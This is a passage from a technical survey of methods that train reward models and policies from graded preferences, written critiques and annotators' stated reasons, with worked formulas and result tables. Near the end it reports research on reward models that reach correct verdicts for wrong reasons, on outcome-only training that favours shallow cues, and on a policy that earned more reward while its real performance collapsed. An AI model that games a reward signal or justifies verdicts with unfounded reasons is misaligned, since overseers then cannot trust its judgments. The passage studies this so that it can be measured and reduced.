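Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these losses comes from a model of how people choose a grade. Developers also have to set the margins, weights or probabilities by hand, and do so again whenever the scale changes. Afsharrad and colleagues instead propose ordinal regression, an established statistical method for ordered categories such as star ratings.

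The method assumes that an annotator perceives the true gap plus some logistic noise, and reports the grade whose interval contains the result. The boundaries between intervals are thresholds, written $\zeta$, which training learns together with the reward model. On a scale from −3 ("B is much better") through 0 (a tie) to 3 ("A is much better"), there are six thresholds. The probability of a positive grade $k$ is

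$$P(\text{grade } k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_k - s)$$

where $s$ is now A's reward minus B's and the top grade has no upper boundary. The likelihood loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the grade that the annotator gave.

Suppose the thresholds are at 1, 2 and 3 and at -1, -2 and -3, and the predicted gap is 1. The model then assigns a probability of 12% to "much better", 15% to "better", 23% to "slightly better", 38% to a tie, and 12% to a preference for B. If the label is "much better", the loss is 2.13, the same as with a margin of 3, because the two formulas are the same for the top grade. They differ for lower grades. If the label is "slightly better" and the predicted gap is 6, the margin loss is 0.007 but the ordinal loss is 4.48, because a gap that wide should have produced a stronger grade.

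Afsharrad and colleagues also tested an all-threshold loss, which doesn't assign probabilities to grades. It adds up a penalty for every threshold:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} = \sum_l -\log \sigma\big(\pm(\zeta_l - s)\big)$$

The sign is positive for thresholds the gap should fall below and negative for thresholds it should exceed, so a prediction three grades off is penalized more than a prediction one grade off. The paper's definition gives a tie and "slightly better" the same interval. This may be a misprint, but if the training code did the same, this loss would have been at a disadvantage.

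Learned thresholds can keep growing during training unless something limits them. If every training pair's reward gap is already in the right interval, doubling all the rewards and thresholds keeps each gap in its interval but moves it further from the boundaries, which lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that no finite solution minimizes the loss in this case. They therefore add a penalty, $\lambda \sum_l \zeta_l^2$, that keeps the thresholds small. This also keeps the rewards in proportion, because the gaps between them have to fit the thresholds. When they left the penalty out, the thresholds grew throughout training.

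They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3, its larger successor. They then measured how often each reward model scored the better response higher on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Averaging the results over the six combinations of model and dataset gives:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Best average score in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 of 12 tests |
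| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |
| Ordinal likelihood, separate thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |

The symmetric version requires the thresholds for preferring B to mirror those for preferring A. This makes sense if the order of the two responses is arbitrary, and it leaves three thresholds to learn instead of six. This version scores highest of these losses on average, but it beats the scaled loss by less than two points on either benchmark. Each result comes from a single training run, and the ranking of the other losses varies by model. On RewardBench, for example, the soft label came last with Llama trained on HelpSteer2 and first with Zephyr trained on the same data.

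These comparisons are between graded losses, so they don't show what the grades themselves add. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this by comparing the symmetric version with a Llama model trained on the same HelpSteer2 pairs without grades. The ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench, 35% fewer than the other model's 433. When it was wrong, it favoured the worse response by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for the other model. These averages are hard to compare because each model has its own units and the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards small.

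The ordinal model can also predict the grade. On HelpSteer3 validation data, it was exactly right about 55% of the time and within one grade about 85% of the time. On a held-out HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. Being within one grade is a lenient standard, because a model that always predicted a tie would meet it whenever the label was "slightly better" in either direction.

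Afsharrad and colleagues also trained three reward models with the older losses and fitted thresholds to them afterward. The best of the three came within one grade on 48.7% of the HelpSteer2 test pairs, which they take as evidence that thresholds and rewards need to be learned together. However, two of the three predicted the exact grade less often than random guessing among seven grades would, so thresholds fitted to the training data transferred badly to new pairs. Overfitting in the reward models could be part of the reason.

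### Allowing for noisier prompts

All these losses assume that people's choices are equally noisy on every prompt. Khorasani and colleagues drop this assumption in a version of DPO with uncertainty-normalised margins. Each prompt $x$ has a noise scale $q(x)$, which can enter the loss in two places:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s - m}{q(x)}\right) \qquad \text{or} \qquad -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s}{q(x)} - m\right)$$

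In the formula on the left, "much better" always means a gap of 3, and the noise scale changes how strictly training enforces it. With a predicted gap of 1, the loss is 4.02 on a clear prompt with $q = 0.5$ and 1.31 on a noisy one with $q = 2$. The formula on the right is appropriate if annotators grade a difference by how clearly it stands out from the noise, and with it the noisy prompt would need a gap of 6.

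The noise scale is hard to estimate because most prompts have only one pair of responses, which isn't enough to tell whether a small gap reflects a noisy prompt or two similar responses. Several pairs may not help either. If A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 2, the margins add up and fit any noise scale. If A instead beats C by 3, the margins don't add up, and the mismatch could determine the scale. Khorasani and colleagues prove a general form of this condition and find that only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3 meet it.

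They therefore estimate the scale from what prompts have in common. They split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models with fixed margins, each on four groups. Each pilot then predicts gaps for the remaining group. A small network learns to predict from the prompt alone where these gaps fall short of the grades, and gives those prompts a larger scale, up to 2. They then freeze the scales and use them to train the final policy. Prompts where the pilots fell short generally count for less, although the shortfall could be due to weaknesses in the pilots rather than disagreement between annotators.

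Their best version also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens, which removes the advantage that long responses have in reaching a margin. The table shows how often a reward model, acting as judge, preferred each method's answers to those of ordinary DPO on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts:

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| Margin of 0.75 per grade | 51.4% | 52.8% |
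| Margin of 1 per grade | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Noise scale applied to gap and margin | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Noise scale applied to gap only | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| SimPO (no grades, adjusts for length) | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Noise scale applied to gap and margin, adjusted for length | 61.5% | 65.3% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about 3.4 points either way, so margins alone made little or no difference. With the larger model, the length-adjusted method won only 56.6% when the noise scale was the same for every prompt, which suggests that learning the scale helped. It is less clear how much the grades helped. SimPO, which ignores grades, did better at 8B than every graded method without a length adjustment, and the main comparisons don't include an ungraded version of the winning method. Khorasani and colleagues trained each method once, and their own method needed five extra pilot models.

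AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions and a different judge. After a correction for length, the same 8B policy won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and DPO won 16.4%.

### Predicting a range of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes what the reward model produces. A language model reads one response and assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, using the probabilities it already gives to those digits as its next token. Training on a binary comparison then maximises the probability that the chosen response gets the higher rating:

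$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} P(A \text{ is rated } i)\, P(B \text{ is rated below } i)$$

If A has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 5, and B is certain to get a 6, the probability that A scores higher than B is 0.6. A response that people disagree about can have probability at both ends of the scale, which a single reward can't represent. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing this loss with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

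To tie the ratings to absolute quality, the method also labels each response as bad, normal or good. Training then moves probability towards ratings of 1–3 for bad responses, 4–6 for normal ones and 7–9 for good ones. If the chosen response is good and the rejected one is bad, any ratings within those ranges satisfy the labels, so training would not push them further apart. A modification called region flooding widens the set of rating pairs that count, so that moving the two ratings towards opposite ends of the scale still improves the training objective.

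On general benchmarks, adding these ratings changed the overall average by between −0.3 and 0.7 points. The ratings there came mostly from an AI model with light human correction. The gains were clearer on role-playing conversations, where the annotation was more careful:

| Method, trained on role-play and general data | Picks the better of two | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73.8% | 66.3% |
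| Bradley–Terry with margin | 75.3% | 67.9% |
| Distribution over ratings | 74.4% | 68.1% |
| Distribution over ratings, with bad/normal/good labels | 75.8% | 70.2% |

The overall score includes three measures of whether the model ranks a good response first or a bad one last in a list, which favours the method that trained on those labels. That method was only half a point ahead of the margin loss at picking the better of two responses.

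### Why Meta dropped the margin

Meta's own tests of the margin on helpfulness data had shown a small gain:

| Accuracy by grade of the pair | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

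The large margins helped most where the responses differed most, but slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. Meta removed the margin a year later because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvements diminished after the company scaled up its data. Meta still filtered out pairs of similar responses before training. As of late 2026, Lambert's textbook still describes no standard way of using preference strength.

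One explanation is that a large set of binary labels already contains most of the information in the grades. Meta's annotators agreed with one another more often when the responses were further apart, so a reward model could learn which differences are large from how consistently people choose. The accuracy figures are compatible with this, since a model trained without any margin was right on 79% of the pairs graded furthest apart and 55% of those graded closest.

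The grades may also have become less informative. As Llama 2 improved, its responses became harder to tell apart, and the share of "negligibly better" pairs rose sharply over 14 weekly batches. Those pairs have a margin of 0, so their loss is the same as it would be without a margin term. If the same thing happened with Llama 3, the margin would have affected a shrinking share of pairs.

Or the loss may have used the grades badly. It pushed Llama 2's reward scores towards two extremes, more so with larger margins, and *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts. The ordinal results partly support this explanation, since a different loss made better use of the same grades. But HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 have roughly 9,000 and 38,000 training pairs, while Meta had 1.4 million for Llama 2, so a better loss could help with the small datasets and still add nothing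 at Meta's scale. Fine distinctions between grades may not matter much either. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every grade one step up or down at random, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, against 84.3% with the original grades.

Khorasani and colleagues tested more directly whether grades contain information. They checked how often one HelpSteer3 annotator chose the same response as the others when the others all agreed. This happened 96.4% of the time when the others' preferences were weak and 100% when they were moderate or strong, so grades do predict agreement. However, perfect agreement across 3,929 votes is so unusual for preference labels that the released data may exclude the sharpest disagreements.

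Accuracy is also a poor test of grades because it depends only on the order of two responses, while grades record how much better one is than the other. As with Cardinal DPO, a margin that barely changes accuracy could still change which improvements a policy makes. Neither Meta's published test nor the ordinal regression benchmarks would detect that effect.

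## How written critiques are used to improve a model's outputs

A critique can describe a better answer than any of those being compared, whereas a label or grade only ranks them. In the rice example, the label "A is better" trains a model to write more like A and less like B, even where B was fine. The critique of B identifies one mistake, the ten-day limit, and corrects it. A model that follows the critique can write a third answer that gives a safe storage time and keeps B's useful advice on containers. That answer could be better than both A and B.

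A training algorithm needs a number or a target text, and a critique is neither. Most methods deal with this by having the model revise its answer with the critique in view, then training it to write such an answer without the critique. The second step matters because a user asking about rice won't supply a critique first. (Critiques can also supervise the reasons that a reward model writes, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *EnGRICH*.)

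### Training on revised answers

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, introduced the basic algorithm, which they later named imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). It has four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt, and a person writes a critique of the answer.
2. A language model reads the prompt, the answer and the critique, and writes several revisions.
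3. A scoring method picks the revision that makes the best use of the critique.
4. Developers fine-tune the original model to produce that revision from the prompt alone.

For the rice question, one revision might change the storage time from ten days to three or four, another might delete it, and a third might drop the advice on containers. Step 3 should select the first revision. Step 4 then makes the model more likely to give the corrected answer when asked again.

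In the first experiment, the researchers wrote 100 critiques of summaries of Reddit posts and generated 20 revisions for each. They chose the revision whose embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, was closest to the critique's. Evaluators preferred summaries from GPT-3 trained on the chosen revisions to those written by the Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-3 trained on the unrevised summaries. With 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

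A year later, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, hired annotators to give feedback on 5,000 posts. For each post, the same annotator compared two summaries, described the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. Choosing revisions by embedding no longer worked any better than choosing at random, probably because many different people had written the critiques. The team instead asked a language model whether each revision used the critique, and scored it by

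$$R = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

averaged over five wordings of the question. Evaluators preferred the revision with the highest score to a random one 56% of the time. But they preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time, so they may have valued length, or the coverage that comes with it, more than faithfulness to the critique.

| Method, with 5,000 training examples | Preferred to the annotators' summaries |
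|---|---|
| Existing instruction-following model | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on that model's summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions (ILF) | 31.3% |
| ILF, then the best of 64 summaries according to a reward model | 50.8% |

The annotators wrote much better summaries than the Reddit users had, so 31% here doesn't indicate worse performance than the earlier 51%. ILF's lead over imitating the annotators directly is small relative to the standard errors of about 1.7 points.

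Binary comparisons did better than critiques in this experiment. A reward model trained on the comparisons, used to pick the best of 64 summaries from the existing model, beat ILF at every dataset size. The test favored this method, which generates 64 summaries for every one from the ILF model. Combining the two methods gave the 50.8% in the last row, which comes from a separate evaluation. The combination beat either method alone, so the critiques and comparisons seem to have provided partly different information.

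In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) applied ILF to short Python problems. They replaced the scoring in step 3 with unit tests, which run a program and check its output. Annotators wrote critiques of failed programs and repaired them. The researchers trained a copy of the model on 44 of these repairs to revise programs using critiques. This copy then produced at least one working revision for 61% of 128 other problems, none of which the original model had solved in 30 attempts.

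Fine-tuning on these 78 working revisions raised the share of test problems that the model solved on the first attempt from 26% to 36%. Training on the annotators' own repairs gave 33%, and training on the dataset's reference solutions gave 22%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the revisions worked best because they stayed close to the model's own way of writing code. They compared the revisions with demonstrations but did not test whether binary labels would have done as well.

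When InstructGPT wrote both the critiques and the revisions, the trained model solved at most 25% of problems. 14% of InstructGPT's critiques identified no errors in a program that didn't work. This evidence for human critics is now old, and current models write much better critiques than InstructGPT did.

### Critiques in reinforcement learning

More recent methods use critiques during reinforcement learning, mostly on maths and code, where a program can check the answer and give it a reward of 1 or 0. The usual algorithm without critiques is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Like the training of generative reward models described earlier, it samples several answers to the same problem and favours those that score above the group's average. Each answer's advantage measures by how much:

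$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_n)$$

If two of eight answers are right, those two get an advantage of 0.75 each and the others get −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A critique could help most in this case, because a revision might produce the first correct answer.

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training problems. In the paper's method, OpenAI's GPT-4o critiques each attempt step by step, and the model revises its attempts when all of them fail. The algorithm adds a few revisions to the group of attempts, choosing correct ones first, before it computes the advantages. The update then treats each added revision as an answer to the problem alone and gives extra weight to words the model would otherwise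 be unlikely to write.

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a critique only after every attempt in a group has failed. GPT-4o writes a single critique for the group, identifying the main issue and the steps to fix it, and the algorithm inserts the critique into the model's reasoning before eight new attempts. If only some succeed, GRPO proceeds as usual. If all eight succeed, their advantages are zero again, so the method pairs them with the failures from the previous round and trains on the pairs with a loss similar to DPO's. If all eight fail, it tries one more round.

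A model trained this way still has the critique in its context when it learns from its new attempts, so it may learn to use critiques without learning to answer well when it has none. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* when they ran GRPO on both first attempts and revisions. The revisions improved, but on most tests the first attempts were little better than those of a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

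Two proposed remedies are self-distillation and feedback modelling. Self-distillation trains a model to do without extra information what it can already do with it. Here, the model learns to write its revision from the prompt alone, and each revision is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts were right, a correct revision gets a weight of 0.75. Subtracting the revisions' own average instead would give them all a weight of zero whenever every revision was right, which is when the critiques have worked best. Feedback modelling trains the model to predict the critique itself, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The model can then learn from every failed attempt, though this training never shows it a corrected answer.

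Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, skip the revision altogether. Their method, SDPO, has the model reread its original attempt $y$ with the feedback $f$ added to the prompt $x$. Each word or part of a word $y_t$ then gets its own advantage:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before that word. Suppose the model gives the word "ten" in the rice answer a probability of 0.4 without the critique and 0.02 with it. The advantage of "ten" is then $\log 0.05$, or about −3. The critique barely changes the probabilities of the words about containers, so their advantages stay near zero. GRPO would give every word in the answer the same advantage.

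The table compares each method with the better of the score-only baselines in the same paper:

| Method | Where the critique enters | Source of the feedback | Test | Score only | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-GRPO | Before a revision | GPT-4o | Average of eight maths and science tests, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7% | 47.1% |
| MulFeRL | In the reasoning before new attempts | GPT-4o | Same tests and model | 40.0% | 46.3% |
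| Self-distillation (Song and colleagues) | Before a revision | Qwen3-235B | MATH-500, Llama 8B | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| Feedback modelling (Song and colleagues) | As text to predict | Qwen3-235B | MATH-500, Llama 8B | 52.6% | 56.7% |
| SDPO | While rereading the attempt | Error messages and failed tests | LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 48.8% |

Gains on logic puzzles were far larger. On puzzles about who is lying, Song and colleagues' Llama model scored 37% with GRPO, 80% with self-distillation and 88% with feedback modelling. Critiques can correct a bad habit, such as declaring every problem impossible, that a score of zero doesn't identify.

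These methods did less well when another team, Li and colleagues, trained several of them on the same maths problems with critiques from GPT-4o. On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO averaged 39.6%, SDPO 38.8%, feedback modelling 39.1% and Critique-GRPO 42.8%. On a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the other three all beat GRPO, but by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. Only Critique-GRPO and the team's own method, MulFeRL, clearly beat GRPO on both models. The team had more reason to tune MulFeRL than its rivals, and SDPO's original tests used error messages, which are usually shorter and more exact than a critique of a proof.

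None of these critiques came from people. Reinforcement learning produces new attempts at every step, so human critics would have to keep writing for as long as training ran. Most of the tasks also have a correct answer that a program can check, so the critiques focus on how to reach it and contain little about what people value. Creative writing comes closest to an exception. On WritingBench, where another model scores each piece out of 10, Song and colleagues' model scored 6.7 with self-distillation, compared with 5.9 with ordinary GRPO.

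### How much comes from the critique itself

A method that revises answers also gives the model more attempts, and one of them might succeed by luck. To find out what the critique adds, researchers can keep the extra attempts but remove the critique or make it uninformative:

| What the researchers measured | Without a useful critique | With the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators prefer the revised summary to the original | 59.4% (told only to improve it) | 63.9% |
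| Model repairs a program within ten tries | 4.0% (critique of a different program) | 13.8% |
| Model solves a maths problem it had repeatedly failed | 7.1% (told only that it was wrong) | 55.4% |
| Average test score after Critique-GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.6% (told only that it was wrong) | 47.1% |
| Average test score after Critique-GRPO, Qwen3-8B | 66.0% (told only that it was wrong) | 68.3% |

In the summarisation experiment, simply asking for an improvement accounted for most of the gain. Picking the best of five revisions then raised the result from 63.9% to 69.1%, so selection contributed about as much as the critique.

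On the hard maths problems, most of the improvement came from explaining the mistake. Giving the model the correct final answer without an explanation helped no more than telling it that it was wrong. However, only a small part of this benefit carried over through training. After training, detailed critiques added 2.5 points to one model's score and 2.2 to the other's. Most of the 2.5-point gain comes from solving three more problems on a 40-problem test and two more on a 30-problem test.

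Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of Critique-GRPO one at a time. Critiques with a randomly chosen revision improved the average by 0.6 points, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely words added 3.1. The extra weight applies only to revisions, so it depends on the critiques, but how a method learns from a revision may matter as much as what the critique contains.

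Song and colleagues found a similar benefit from the content of critiques. When they replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation performed worse on both puzzles and maths.

The gains might also come from GPT-4o being better at maths than the models it was correcting, since its critiques could pass on parts of the solution. Li and colleagues tested four critics with their 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 61.2% with GRPO. MulFeRL reached 68.4% with GPT-4o as the critic and 65.6% with a frozen copy of the model itself, so more than half of the gain didn't need a stronger critic. With a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, MulFeRL scored 61.3%, and the other three critique-based methods fell about 3 points below GRPO. The model still got its extra attempts with this critic, so attempts guided by poor critiques helped little or not at all.

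SDPO avoids this question because it makes no extra attempts, but the text of the feedback still doesn't explain all of its gains. When the only feedback was a score, Hübotter and colleagues had the model reread its failed attempts alongside a successful one from the same group. This method reached 70.2% on science and tool-use tasks, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

### Revisions that miss the point

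A model can also produce a better-looking revision that ignores the critique. It might tidy the rice answer, add a warning about bacteria, and leave the ten-day figure unchanged. In the 2023 summarisation study, crowd workers checked whether revisions dealt with the critique's most important point. Only 57.4% of the selected revisions did, compared with 30.8% when the model hadn't seen the critique. People who wrote a summary from scratch, also without seeing the critique, covered the point 74.0% of the time. ILF would train on the selected revisions whether or not they fixed the problem.

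In maths and code this matters less, because automated checks can reject any revision that is still wrong. But critiques that ask for several changes are harder for a model to follow. Chen and colleagues found that the more bugs a critique mentioned, the less often the revised program worked. They suggest splitting up such critiques so that the model makes one change at a time.

Open-ended questions have no such check, and people also ignore critiques. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a part of Nvidia's dataset in which annotators wrote critiques of 50 to 250 words for about 82,000 responses. A separate group then edited about 14,000 responses to follow the critiques. At first, many editors made the changes they personally thought were needed instead of following the critiques, and they tended to shorten the response because deleting is easier than writing. Nvidia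 had some of these edits redone. It also asked editors to summarize their changes, and used a language model to remove any critique that the summary didn't reflect.

A model trained on the finished edits often returned the original response unchanged. Good edits keep most of the text, so a model that learns to imitate them word by word can get most words right by copying. Nvidia therefore built preference pairs from about 3,300 responses. Half the pairs set a good edit against an edit that ignored the critique, and the other half set a good edit against an exact copy of the original. Training on these pairs teaches the model that following the critique matters, which imitation alone had failed to do.

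The dataset can also help with the shortage of human critics, because a model can learn from it to write similar critiques. In Nvidia's system, one model drafts a response, a second critiques it and a third edits it before the user sees it. By combining many drafts, critiques and edits, the system scored 92.7 on Arena-Hard in March 2025, just ahead of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 at 92.3. Both the extra attempts and the critiques contributed to that score.

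### Critiques applied too widely

Even when a revision follows the critique exactly, a model trained on it can apply the correction too broadly, because one corrected answer doesn't show where the correction stops applying. A model trained on the rice critique might learn that cooked rice keeps for three or four days in the fridge, but it might also give the same limit for frozen rice or add safety warnings to every recipe.

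Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, measured this problem with 100 instructions meant for particular situations, such as avoiding emojis in emails to one's boss. They wrote half of the instructions and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Their method, C3PO, has GPT-4 invent prompts where the instruction applies, and similar-looking prompts where it doesn't. If the instruction is to answer Python coding questions with code alone, a question about whether Python is more popular than another language should still get a normal answer. A third set of prompts has nothing to do with the instruction. The training loss is

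$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{applies}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{similar})$$

The first term trains the model to prefer a revised answer to its original one. The other two terms are ordinary fine-tuning on the model's original answers, which keeps its behaviour the same elsewhere. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of these two terms.

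In the table, the first column would be 1 if the model followed the instruction much better than before wherever the instruction applied. The second column would be 0 if the model's behaviour didn't change anywhere else.

| Method | Improvement where the instruction applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Put the instruction in every prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, but first reason about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
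| Fine-tune on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on revised and original answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The last step of ILF, fine-tuning on revised answers, changed the model's behaviour on other prompts more than half as much as on the intended ones. C3PO reduced that proportion to about a quarter, and the model followed the instruction more often. Plain DPO uses the same revised answers, so comparing it with C3PO suggests that most of the benefit comes from also showing the model where not to change its behaviour.

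Critiques of single answers would be a harder test. Stephan and colleagues' instructions all indicated when they applied, so GPT-4 could work out which prompts each instruction covered. The annotator who wrote that ten days is unsafe didn't say whether this held for other leftovers, or for rice in the freezer. A language model writing the training prompts would have to guess, and the model being fine-tuned would then learn that guess. The annotator could prevent this by adding a sentence about when the correction applies.

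## Training reward models to give the reasons people give

Developers can use people's comments to train the model that judges answers as well as the model that writes them. They can reward a generative reward model both for reaching the right verdict and for giving the reasons that annotators gave.

Training reward models to give the reasons people give is worth doing because outcome-only training can reward guessing. When there are only two possible verdicts, a random guess matches the human label half the time. In maths, by contrast, bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer because there are so many possible wrong ones. Suppose a reward model finds the deciding fault in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, but a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses. Outcome-only training then reinforces the reasons it wrote for those guesses as strongly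 as its sound ones.

### How often right verdicts have the wrong reasons

In January 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues introduced a method called RM-NLHF (reward modeling from natural language human feedback). They first used HelpSteer3 to measure how often models reach the right verdict with a flawed assessment, meaning one whose main arguments didn't sufficiently match the annotators'. When the verdict was right, the assessment was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches, including those for its own assessments. On maths problems, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

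Some flawed assessments contain false claims, while others criticise a minor fault and miss the main one. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model wrote that both answers about the French Revolution were factually correct and chose the better organised one. The annotator had chosen the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

The human reasons come from the preference part of HelpSteer3, which covers general conversation, code, science and several languages. Annotators explained their choice and commented on each response, so the text mixes rationales with critiques. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the comments on a pair of responses to a user who insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The first response suggests that Geoffrey Howe, one of Thatcher's ministers, may have spoken of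 being "mesmerized". Two of the three annotators objected that nothing supports this, and one of them also found the response's discussion of metaphor irrelevant. The third preferred the other response because it challenged the user's mistake more directly.

Wang, Liu and colleagues used such comments to measure what they call rationale consistency, the share of the annotators' reasons that a model also gives. GPT-5 splits the comments into separate points and drops vague remarks, duplicates and contradictions. For the Thatcher pair, this left three points: the unsupported claim about Howe, the failure to deny the hypnosis, and the irrelevant discussion. The model under test lists its own reasons, usually five, and another language model scores how well each one matches each human point, from 0 to 1. Each reason can count towards only one point, so a single broad remark can't match them all.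 The score for a pair is

$$\frac{\text{total score of the best one-to-one matching}}{\text{number of human points}}$$

If a model's list fully matched the point about Howe, half matched the one about the failure to deny the hypnosis, and missed the third, it would score 1.5 out of 3, or 0.5.

Across 1,000 pairs, the best of 19 models averaged only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models chose the same response as the annotators. Like the annotators, o3 cited the other response's failure to stay within the limit or name the product. o3-mini instead cited as strengths the chosen response's emoji and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

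Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", by which they mean only a right verdict reached for the wrong reason. The phrase usually refers to a model that hides its real goals during training.

Reward models that reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons can harm the policies trained with them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B earned steadily more reward but its performance on other tests collapsed. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave the wrong reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The two models also differ in size and training, so their reasons may not explain the whole difference.

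Lai and colleagues then correlated several reward models' benchmark scores with the quality of the policies trained with them. Accuracy correlated with policy quality at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of pairs where both the verdict and the reason were right correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. But the comparison covers only a handful of reward models, most of them versions of the same two Qwen models, and one collapsed policy can dominate a correlation from such a small sample.

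The size of the problem also depends on the measure. By Lai and colleagues' measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the wrong reason for only 12% of its right verdicts on HelpSteer3, less than half the figure from RM-NLHF. Their measure counts a reason as right if the assessment identified the deciding factor, and doesn't penalise additional points.

### What outcome-only training does to the reasons

Outcome-only training can make a reward model's reasons worse while its verdicts improve. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model this way, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. They also had DeepSeek-R1 label common faults in its reasons. The share that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Reasons about style alone and claims that nobody could check against the responses also became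 more common.

Before training, the model usually cited something specific, such as the location of an error. Afterwards it more often wrote that a response was "more detailed" or that some code had a logical error, without locating it. The proposed explanation is that checking evidence takes work but hardly affects the reward, so training favours cues that are easier to use.

Wang, Wang and colleagues found a similar difference in vocabulary. Their outcome-only reward model relied on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", and used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs across its assessments. The same model trained with RM-NLHF used 4,436, with words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" appearing more often.

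The damage varies between models. In Lai and colleagues' tests, outcome-only training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of right verdicts with the wrong reason rose from 40% to 47%. On RewardBench 2, that share rose from 20% to 29%. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, it changed by about one or two points on each of three benchmarks, falling slightly on HelpSteer3.

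### Turning human reasons into a reward

To reward good reasons, a developer needs a score for how well an assessment matches the human comments. In RM-NLHF, GPT-5-mini extracts the core arguments from each text and counts those that make the same point about the same response. If the annotator identified a fatal error, only that error counts on the human side. Precision, $P$, is the share of the reward model's arguments that match, and recall, $R$, is the share of the human arguments that it found. The similarity score combines them:

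$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

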